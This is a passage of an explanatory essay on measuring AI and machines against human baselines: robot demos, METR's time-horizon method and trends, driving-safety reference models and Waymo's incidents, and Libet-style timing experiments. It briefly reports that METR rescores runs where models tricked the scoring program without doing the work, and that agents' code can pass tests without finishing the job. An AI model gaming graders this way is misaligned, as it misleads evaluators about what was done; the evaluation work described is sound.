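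By early 2026, robots could do much more than Moravec's wording suggests. In April 2025 the San Francisco company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes absent from its training data, though it did not do so reliably. In November the company reported that its robots had made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. The roboticist Benjie Holson had published a list of household challenges for robots, and in December Physical Intelligence attempted several of them, including making a peanut butter sandwich and turning a sock inside out. Its robots succeeded about half the time on average. In January 2026 another company, Figure, released a video of its humanoid robot unloading and reloading a dishwasher in about four minutes without human control.

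Companies have filmed robots making a sandwich and loading a dishwasher, which no one-year-old can do, so Moravec's comparison no longer holds as he stated it. Robots still fall far short of adults, most of whom can turn a sock inside out every time, in anyone's house, without practising on that sock. The companies also chose what to film, and most of their demonstrations lack a human baseline.

A test from October 2025 helps separate the reasons for the gap. Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried Neo, a $20,000 household robot from 1X. It took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a nearby fridge and five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset controlled the robot throughout, so the delay can be attributed to the robot's body and the awkwardness of remote control rather than to a lack of intelligence. Moravec's explanation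 concerns the brain, but part of what he observed may be due to human hands, which are strong, quick and full of touch sensors.

The supply of data probably explains much of the rest. The internet holds a great deal of text and photographs but almost no record of how hard a hand grips a wet plate. Physical Intelligence trained its first general model, in 2024, on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Ng estimated that speech recognition, a much narrower task, needed more than that. If data is the main constraint, robots should improve as companies collect more of it, and how long ago a skill evolved will matter little. If robots stall despite abundant data, Moravec's account will be considerably more plausible.

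### From one second to one year

In May 2023 Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed defining levels of AGI in terms of human time. He called a system a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would have to recognise objects and answer trivia questions. A one-minute AGI would have to answer questions about short passages and carry out simple computer tasks. One-hour tasks include exams and much of white-collar work, while one-month tasks include writing large software applications and carrying out plans such as founding a company.

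Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs and nearly one-minute AGIs. His scheme uses time because longer tasks require things that shorter ones don't, such as keeping a plan coherent, noticing mistakes and learning along the way. He also extended it to groups of experts, so that a superintelligence might be a system that outperforms all of humanity working together for a year.

The proposal improves on "human-level" by naming the people and the conditions. It still leaves "most cognitive tasks" undefined, and someone would have to choose and weight those tasks before testing a system. Ngo's grade also assumes that a system good at most one-hour tasks will be good at most one-second ones. This is far from true of today's models, which can write a competent legal memo but fail to see which way a cyclist is facing.

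### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, turned a narrower version of the idea into a measurement. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined the 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks the agents complete.

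METR starts with a set of self-contained tasks that a program can score. The January 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks are essentially looking up a fact, and longer ones include training a classifier. A long task has to be a single piece of work that several people couldn't simply divide between them, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

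METR then pays skilled people to make timed attempts at the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. Each task usually gets about four attempts, according to Nguyen and Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). METR discards the failures and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so a single slow person has less influence on the result. METR couldn't get a valid measurement for 29 per cent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

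Each model attempts every task about six times, using software that lets it run commands and see the results. METR's staff check for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program without doing the work, and rescore them. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time in minutes. A higher α means a more capable model, and β determines how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Because of the logarithm, going from one minute to two minutes counts as much as going from one hour to two hours. The 50 per cent horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* = 0.5, and the 80 per cent horizon is the value at which *p* = 0.8.

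tdo (2025) reports in *tdko's Shortform* that METR measured a 50 per cent horizon of 137 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5. These two points are enough to recover the curve. At 80 per cent, the odds of success are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. At 50 per cent, the odds are even, and the logarithm is 0. Going from 25 to 137 minutes takes 2.45 doublings, so β is 1.386 / 2.45, or about 0.565. Setting the right-hand side to zero at 137 minutes gives α = 4.01. With these values, the formula predicts GPT-5's chance of success on a task of any length.

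| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's success rate falls along a shallow curve as tasks get longer. It has about a one in four chance of completing a task that takes a person a full working day, but it fails one in sixteen tasks that take a person five minutes. Extending the same curve to 99 per cent reliability gives a horizon of about 30 seconds. METR does not publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring one properly would require many more very short tasks and a single faulty task could distort the result.

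A 50 per cent success rate on two-hour tasks is an average, and a model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. Something other than length evidently determines which tasks it can do, so human time predicts the average success rate fairly well but success on an individual task rather poorly.

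### From fifty minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the leading models of March 2025 had a time horizon of around 50 minutes, and found that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-4, released in 2023, has an estimated horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 50 minutes a few months later, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the paper's co-authors.

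By spring 2026 the best models were succeeding at most of the tasks, and METR was running out of hard ones. In January it had doubled the number of tasks of eight hours or more, to 31, but it had measured human times for only five of them (METR, 2026). The results had also become more sensitive to statistical choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. In May it added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

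METR therefore built a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported in November that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows about tenfold each year, compared with just over threefold at the old seven-month doubling time. The models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

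Forecasters who knew the data well came close to this result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* recounts a prediction from early 2026 that the horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. The forecaster soon decided that this was far too low, but it turned out to be close for public models, allowing for the change of tasks. In an informal poll of METR staff, twelve respondents gave an average probability of 68 per cent that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and ten gave an average of 29 per cent that it would pass 32 hours.

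### Whose time counts

METR times professionals who have about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Their skill makes them a demanding human baseline, but they start each task with little or no knowledge of the project, which weakens the baseline. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors, and accepts that its times probably overestimate how long an expert needs for similar work in an ordinary job.

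Kwa and colleagues also looked at a few real problems in METR's own code, and found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. Nobody has checked whether that ratio holds for today's longest tasks, but if it does, a 27-hour task would take someone who knew the project between one and a half and five and a half hours. The shorter figures are more relevant to whether an agent can replace a long-serving engineer, and the longer ones to whether it can replace a contractor.

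METR's decision to discard failed attempts has the opposite effect. People who fail a hard task would probably have needed longer than those who succeed, so leaving them out makes the task look shorter than it is. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failures into account raises models' horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The horizons would also have shifted by a factor of 2.3 if METR had consistently used people who were faster or slower than its actual group by about as much as individuals differ from one another.

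Human time also depends on the tools people are allowed to use. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's approach to unusual machine-learning problems and uses a median AI researcher working without AI assistance as its baseline. On some of METR's longest tasks, however, the people being timed could use language models. This help shortens the human time and so lowers the measured horizon. It also makes the meaning of "human time" less clear, since a baseline that includes AI assistance will keep shrinking as the assistants improve.

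These errors affect the level of the horizon much more than its growth. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, all the models' horizons shift by that factor and the trend stays the same. However, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and understate the growth. METR has not published the data needed to check this.

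The logarithmic scale itself is open to question. Nguyen and Fithian used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. They found that it did rise fairly steadily, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly changed. A model that could do the two-minute tasks could do many of the 30-minute ones too, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid progress of 2023 and 2024 was therefore less impressive than it looked. The flat range doesn't explain the growth since then, which took place where the scale works better.

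### Outside software

METR's horizon is based mostly on software tasks, and models' horizons can be very different in other domains. In July 2025 Thomas Kwa and a colleague applied the method to other benchmarks. Horizons on mathematics and science questions were about as long as in software. They were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer by looking at the screen, though they were growing at a similar rate. Tesla's driver-assistance system, the nearest thing to a physical task in the comparison, improved much more slowly. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

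Differences this large limit the use of human time as a common scale. Within software, tasks that take people an hour are harder for models than tasks that take a minute, but this relationship does not hold across fields. A model that succeeds at a 20-hour programming task can fail to trace a line that a child follows with a finger in seconds. Moravec's paradox describes comparisons between fields reasonably well, and Ngo's and METR's scales describe comparisons within software. A claim that AI has "a 27-hour time horizon" is therefore meaningless without a specified field.

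Even within software, METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each has clear instructions and a program that checks the answer, while an employee's task often has neither. In another follow-up study in August 2025, METR gave an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the automatic tests 38 per cent of the time, but human reviewers judged none of the passing code ready to use without changes, because of problems such as missing documentation. Later models are much better, but they could still pass tests without finishing the job.

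Models did worse on the tasks in METR's November update that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these tasks. When models had to design new evaluations of AI, METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that companies train models by rewarding correct answers, which works well when a computer can check the answer but poorly when quality is a matter of opinion or takes months to become clear. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

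*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is very wide. It compares horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability with figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well models do on tasks inside those companies. At 80 per cent reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. It estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model at the start of September 2026, while its ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

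Those figures are the most serious evidence against reading METR's chart as a description of work, but they probably overstate the gap. Naam's long horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements. An 80 per cent horizon on real tasks is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If more than a fifth of the requests at every length are impossible or too vague, no model can reach 80 per cent at any length. METR removes such tasks from its set, which an employer can't do. Anthropic has published no comparable data, so the companies' figures may not represent the best systems in use. Even if these problems accounted for most of a 33-fold difference, a several-fold gap would remain.

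### What the trend implies

The time horizon has had an unusual influence on expectations about AI. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario of rapid AI takeoff, called the time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. A Google DeepMind engineer described it as many people's introduction to the argument that AI will matter greatly.

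A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings beyond 27 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings beyond. At one doubling every 3.6 months, models would reach month-long tasks in September 2027 and year-long tasks in autumn 2028. At the older rate of one doubling every seven months, they would reach month-long tasks in mid-2028 and year-long tasks in mid-2030.

By the same arithmetic, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the human times shifts the forecast dates by only about four months at the current rate. A 33-fold gap between benchmarks and real work would delay them by about 18 months if performance improved as fast on real work as on the benchmark. Naam's more damaging claim is that performance improves more slowly on real work, and that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. If he is right, the extrapolated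 dates are a poor guide to real work. A few months of one company's data is weak evidence for that conclusion, but METR's chart can't rule it out.

METR's method doesn't guarantee that the growth will continue. The statistical model doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian point out, so the exponential trend is an observation with no theory behind it. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, written after the January update, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error takes up so much of companies' computing budgets that they can no longer increase it as quickly. The November figures show no slowdown so far.

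The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. This is roughly the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers without AI. The revision relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. However, a 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks is weak support for a forecast about research as a whole, because research depends heavily on choosing what to work on and models still do badly on METR's judgement tasks.

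The appropriate success rate for assessing risk depends on what happens after a failure. A hospital handing over part of its software to an agent needs a reliability far above 50 per cent, and the time horizon at that reliability may be minutes or seconds. Someone using an agent to break into computer systems can let it fail repeatedly with few consequences, so even a 5 per cent chance of success on a very long task could be dangerous. If GPT-5's curve holds for tasks that long, its success rate falls to 5 per cent on tasks that take people about 85 hours. Agents also work several times faster than people, which leaves a supervisor less time to notice that something has gone wrong.

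## The careful driver as a safety standard

Regulators and engineers have based a safety standard for self-driving cars on how quickly an attentive human driver notices danger and brakes. The standard can't be zero crashes, because some are unavoidable, such as when a lorry swerves towards a car that has nowhere to go. Instead, an automated car is usually expected to avoid any crash that a good human driver would have avoided. To apply this standard, someone has to specify in seconds and metres how a good driver performs.

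### The driver in Regulation No. 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) contains one such specification. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake by themselves on motorways while a person in the driving seat stays ready to take over. The original speed limit was 60 km/h, which an amendment in force since January 2023 raised to 130 km/h. A system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To help decide which collisions are preventable, an annex describes two mathematical models of a "competent and careful" human driver. If the modelled driver avoids a crash in simulation, the automated system should avoid it too.

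The simpler of the two could be called the threshold model. In a cut-in, where another car moves into the gap ahead from the next lane, it works in four steps:

1. All drivers wander a little, so the model ignores the other car until its centre is more than 0.375 m from the middle of its lane.
2. The model takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk.
3. Another 0.75 seconds pass before braking starts.
4. The braking force builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s², which is an emergency stop on a dry road.

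The model brakes only if the cars are less than two seconds from colliding at their current speeds, and it never steers. It takes 1.15 seconds to start braking, nearly eight times the 150 milliseconds the brain takes to begin telling animals from other things. A driver also has to work out where the other car is going and move a foot to the brake.

Suppose the automated car is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) and a car in the next lane at 72 km/h (20 m/s), so the gap between them closes at 10 m/s. The slower car starts to move into the automated car's lane. Once it is 0.375 m from the middle of its own lane, the gap shrinks in the model as follows.

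| Stage | Time | Gap used up |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking force building up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | 21 m |

While the braking force builds up, the closing speed falls by half of 7.6 × 0.6, or 2.3 m/s, which leaves 7.7 m/s. Braking away that remaining speed at 7.6 m/s² uses another 7.7² / (2 × 7.6), or 3.9 m, of the gap. The crash therefore counts as preventable if the gap was more than 21 m when the slower car left the middle of its lane, and the faster car closes more than half of that distance before its brakes take effect.

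The annex is guidance, but the main text also contains a binding formula for cut-ins. It applies when the intruding car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the line, provided that its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must avoid the crash if the time to collision at that point is more than

*v* / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed. This is the time a car needs if it waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². At 10 m/s it comes to 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 m. If the slower car moves sideways at 1 m/s in a lane of ordinary width, its tyre gets there roughly 0.8 seconds after it left the middle of its lane, when the gap was about 20 m. The formula and the threshold model therefore agree closely in this example, although the formula starts the clock later and allows a shorter delay.

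### Two careful drivers who disagree

The annex's other model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 4 m/s² when a situation is merely uncomfortable and up to 6 m/s² when a crash is imminent. It also assumes the car ahead might brake hard at any moment, so it requires a long gap.

The Fuzzy Safety Model and the threshold model are both meant to represent the same competent and careful driver. With the speeds above and a gap of 60 m, the Fuzzy Safety Model starts braking 0.75 seconds after the slower car begins to move across, and aims for the full deceleration of 4 m/s². The threshold model does not respond until the gap has shrunk to 20 m.

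Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, compared both models with real drivers. They used recordings from an American project that had fitted cameras and radar to the cars of more than 3,000 volunteers, and reconstructed 38 cut-ins that nearly ended in a crash. In each one they removed the volunteer's braking, kept the car at a constant speed and let a model take over. The threshold model generally braked later than the volunteers and crashed in three of the 38. The Fuzzy Safety Model generally braked much earlier than the volunteers, perhaps because it is too sensitive to small sideways movements.

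The comparison is somewhat unfair to the threshold model. Every volunteer in the sample had avoided the crash, so the sample left out drivers who reacted too late. It also left out distracted drivers and those who had steered to avoid the crash. A model of a typical attentive driver might well crash in a few of these situations. But the regulation's model is supposed to represent a careful driver, and it is awkward if ordinary volunteers outperform it. Olleja and colleagues also note that the regulation gives no source for the model's parameters, so it is hard to check whether 0.4 or 0.75 seconds was a sensible choice.

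### Reaction time as a product of surprise

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, uses a more elaborate model. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), its researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues argue that a fixed reaction time misrepresents people, because the same driver reacts quickly in one situation and slowly in another. It is also often unclear when to start measuring the reaction time. If the car in front brakes gently and then harder, the emergency has no single starting point.

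Waymo measures response time from the moment something surprises the driver. Drivers constantly predict what others on the road will do, and the more an event contradicts their prediction, the more surprising it is. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) treats the response as a build-up of surprising evidence that the driver needs to act. When the car in front brakes hard, the evidence arrives almost at once and the driver responds quickly. When it slows gradually, each moment is only slightly surprising, so Waymo (2022) expects a longer response time. The researchers fit the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes in which the drivers were watching the road.

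Waymo named the resulting reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, acknowledge that no such person exists, since everyone looks away from the road sometimes. The simulation also tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, then keeps whichever turned out best, which gives NIEON an advantage over real drivers, who have to pick one without seeing the outcomes first.

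The 2022 study tested NIEON on fatal crashes that had happened over ten years in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its first commercial service. An earlier simulation had replaced the human drivers in these crashes with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose unexpected action had created the danger, and 82 per cent when it replaced the driver who had to respond. Scanlon and colleagues then substituted NIEON for the Waymo car in the 16 situations where the simulated car had needed urgent evasive action. The Waymo car avoided 12 of the 16 crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93 per cent, while NIEON avoided 10 and reduced the risk by 84 per cent.

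A difference of two crashes in 16 could easily be chance, and Waymo was testing its own product. NIEON's score is probably more informative than the gap. A model with roughly human reactions prevented most of these fatal crashes, so slow reflexes were probably not the main cause of the deaths. Police had reported that many of the drivers were impaired. In the terms introduced earlier, drivers mostly have the competence, but their performance fails when they are drunk or distracted. However, NIEON began each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so part of its success came from the software's cautious driving beforehand.

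In June 2026 Waymo (2026) introduced a successor, ReD ("Reference Driver"), developed with Delft University of Technology. The preprint, *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), reports the effects of removing human limitations from the model one at a time. Without the time needed to move a foot between pedals, it braked about 0.2 seconds sooner. When it no longer expected other drivers to follow the usual norms of traffic, it reacted faster at an intersection and avoided nearly every crash, but it became unrealistically cautious because it had to prepare for everything the other car could physically do. Human reactions are thus slow partly because drivers trust one another, and traffic would hardly move without that trust.

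### Average, attentive or as good as possible

A safety standard can compare a machine with the average driver, an attentive driver or the best response that is physically possible. The choice matters even in the simple cut-in above, where the regulation's attentive driver needs a gap of 21 m. A driver who looks at a phone for one second before noticing the other car needs 31 m, while a car with the same brakes and no delay would need only 9.5 m.

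The average driver is the right baseline for deciding whether a fleet of robotaxis reduces injuries. If the robotaxis replace ordinary driving, which includes drunk and sleepy driving, any crash rate below the average prevents some injuries, and holding the cars back until they are nearly perfect leads to avoidable deaths. But a car could have a below-average crash rate and still regularly hit pedestrians whom any sober person would have seen. Few people would accept this just because there were fewer crashes overall, and a passenger who would otherwise have driven sober and alert might be worse off.

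Comparing the car with an attentive driver deals with this problem, because the comparison applies to each type of situation separately. It also resembles how a court judges a crash, by asking what a reasonable person would have done. Its weakness is that it excuses a machine for human limitations the machine doesn't have, such as the time needed to move a foot between pedals. The regulation allows for the possibility that an automated system could prevent some crashes that the modelled driver can't. It also requires the system to avoid any collision it can safely avoid without causing another. That seems to call for the best possible response, but the annex gives numbers only for the human driver's response.

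The best possible response is a useful goal for engineers but a poor legal minimum. The figure of 9.5 m assumes a car that brakes the moment a neighbour drifts 0.375 m off centre, and such a car would often brake unnecessarily and risk being hit from behind. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) similarly argues that a reference driver that is too careful leaves the car unable to get anywhere.

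Waymo combines two of these approaches. It requires its software to match or beat NIEON within each group of similar situations, such as conflicts with cyclists, but not in every simulation. This is stricter than using an overall average, because good results in common situations can't hide bad ones with cyclists. However, the standard depends heavily on who defines the groups, and Waymo does that itself.

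### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo's best-known safety figure compares its cars with the average driver. In November 2026 *Fortune* reported Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, in which its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Under its published method, Waymo counts every crash in which someone reports an injury, whoever was at fault, and divides the total by the miles driven. The human rate comes from police records in the same cities. Waymo raises it to allow for injury crashes not reported to the police, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most.

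The human crash rate includes drunk, speeding and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't directly show that a Waymo car is safer than a careful person. But to match Waymo's rate, attentive drivers would need to have fewer than a fifth as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver. Nobody has measured attentive drivers' crash rate well. Researchers can't simply subtract crashes involving phones because, as Scanlon and colleagues point out, drivers who put down their phones tend to find other distractions. A fivefold advantage still seems unlikely, since even a perfectly attentive driver can get hit from behind at a red light.

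The figure is weaker evidence about deaths. Americans die on the roads a little more than once per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, and probably fewer on slow city streets. With so few deaths expected, even a large reduction would be hard to distinguish from chance. Waymo also did the analysis itself and compared new, well-maintained cars with human-driven vehicles of every age. An independent analysis could correct for vehicle age, but it will take more driving to show whether deaths fall.

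### The closed freeway

The total is also weak evidence about freeways, which Waymo had opened to its cars in only five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). One car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic, according to *Fortune*.

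California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard" (MyNewsLA, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. It says that no collisions or injuries resulted.

Since nobody was injured, these incidents would not have changed the 82 per cent figure. A test of reaction time would probably have missed the problem too, because a car can drive into a closure without any sudden hazard, and a faster response would not help a car that has misinterpreted the situation. The car had to recognise that the road was closed, and that a patrol vehicle holding back traffic is giving an order and is not just an obstacle to pass. This is more like the tests of implied meaning in scenes than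 like spotting an animal at a glance.

Regulation No. 157 avoids much of this difficulty by relying on the driver. It lists road construction and approaching police vehicles among the events that may require the system to hand back control. A robotaxi has no driver, so its software has to handle such events itself, and the regulation's reaction-time model provides no standard for that.

These incidents don't show that Waymo's cars are worse than people at respecting closures, because people also drive into roadworks and there is no good baseline for how often they do it per mile. But cars that run the same software are likely to repeat a mistake until engineers correct it, whereas after one person misreads a closure, the next driver may well read it correctly. That makes a few incidents more worrying than the same number among human drivers.

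The reference drivers also omit much of what people do to prevent emergencies. Both models in the regulation can only brake. NIEON does not choose its own speed or following distance before a conflict, so it can't show whether a good driver would have slowed down beside a row of parked cars in case a child ran out. These models also don't test whether a driver can follow a police officer's hand signals or tell from a pedestrian's glance that she is about to cross. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, make the same criticism of simulated testing in general. They find that it concentrates on avoiding collisions, and they propose scoring driving behaviour more widely, both in tests and after the cars are on the road.

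### The rules of 2026

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, which require vehicles to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). One part, UN Regulation No. 185, covers vehicles from small four-wheelers to buses and lorries, according to the UN's economic commission for Europe (UNECE, 2026). The other part is a global technical regulation, which countries such as the United States can adopt or adapt through their own legal processes.

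The new rules keep the careful driver but rely much less on timings. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft technical regulation by the American law firm Sidley, finds no numerical performance requirements in the draft. Instead, the manufacturer has to submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and real roads, and the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the cars and reporting incidents after they go on sale.

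This approach suits the freeway incidents better than a reaction time does, because a safety case can cover roadworks and police instructions, but it also gives manufacturers more freedom to decide what a careful driver would do. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) contains an explanatory note for Regulation No. 185 that Britain proposed in May 2026. Under the proposal, manufacturers would explain how they apply the competent and careful driver standard, and could use either a reference driver or a set of expected behaviours. Authorities will have to examine those explanations closely, because one of the two official models in Regulation No. 157 brakes for a car 60 m ahead and the other does not.

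## Decisions made before awareness and the explanations that follow

A driver who brakes for a car that cuts in can usually say afterwards why she did it. Psychologists have tested whether such explanations describe what happened, and found that sometimes they don't. In some experiments, brain activity leading up to a movement began before people were aware of wanting to move. In others, people gave confident reasons for choices they had not made. Both results now appear in arguments about AI, because language models also produce explanations of their own behavior, and researchers can check some of these against what happened inside the model.

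### Half a second before a movement

In 1965 Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered that the voltage at the scalp changes slowly before people move voluntarily. This change, the readiness potential, can begin a second or more before the movement. Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, investigated when the conscious wish to move appears.

Their main results come from five students, who watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. The students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it, then reported where the spot had been when they first felt the urge. The potential is too faint to measure reliably from a single movement, so the team averaged it over series of 40 movements.

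| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in typical series without planning | 535 ms |
| Student reports first wanting to move | about 200 ms |
| Student reports actually moving | about 85 ms |

In the typical unplanned series, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the reported wish to move. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously, but Libet did not deny free will. *Free will beyond confusion* points out that he took the potential to show only that a movement had been initiated, and a person can still cancel a movement at that stage.

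The last row of the table shows a problem with the clock, because the students reported moving before their muscles became active. They also reported a faint pulse to the hand about 50 milliseconds too early. Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026), in *Decoding time from space*, review more than a century of work with such clocks and find that the pointer's speed, the viewer's attention and practice all shift the reported times. Researchers can measure the error for a pulse because they know when it occurred, but they have no independent way to time an urge. The order of events in Libet's experiment is still more secure than the exact figures, because an error of 50 milliseconds is too small to close a gap of 350, and correcting for the error found with the pulse would widen the gap slightly.

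### Seven seconds in a scanner

Libet's students chose only when to move. In 2008, Soon, Brass and colleagues let people choose both when to press a button and which of two to press, one under each index finger (*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*). Participants lay in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain and watched a letter that changed every half second. They pressed a button when they felt the urge, then reported which letter had been showing when they decided. In 89 per cent of cases, they reported deciding within the last second before the press.

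The team trained a program to recognise the patterns of brain activity that went with each button. A region at the very front of the brain carried some information about the choice seven seconds before people reported making it. Changes in blood flow lag behind brain activity, so the activity itself may have occurred up to ten seconds before the reported choice.

This lead is much longer than Libet's, and misreading a clock could not explain it. But critics have objected that the predictions were at most 60 per cent accurate, when guessing would achieve 50 (Smith, 2011, *Taking Aim at Free Will*). Such a small advantage suggests that the brain was biased towards one button, and a person with such a bias can still press the other. Some of the advantage may also come from habit, because people are bad at choosing randomly. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska found that a program could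 predict such choices about as well from a person's previous presses alone. Soon and colleagues had checked that activity from one trial did not carry over into the next, but a habit could still affect both the brain activity and the choice.

Predictions improve closer to the decision. The surgeon Itzhak Fried recorded individual neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. About 700 milliseconds before the reported decision, his team could predict its timing with more than 80 per cent accuracy. Activity like this could reflect a decision already made or one still in progress.

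### Random fluctuations that look like a plan

The most influential reply to Libet holds that the early part of the readiness potential is not a plan at all. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, start from a standard model of decisions, in which activity builds up until it crosses a threshold and triggers a response. Normally evidence drives the build-up. Libet's task provides no evidence about when to move, so random noise in the brain largely determines the moment. In each short time step Δ*t*, the activity *x* changes by

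Δ*x* = (*I* − *kx*)Δ*t* + *c*ξ√Δ*t*

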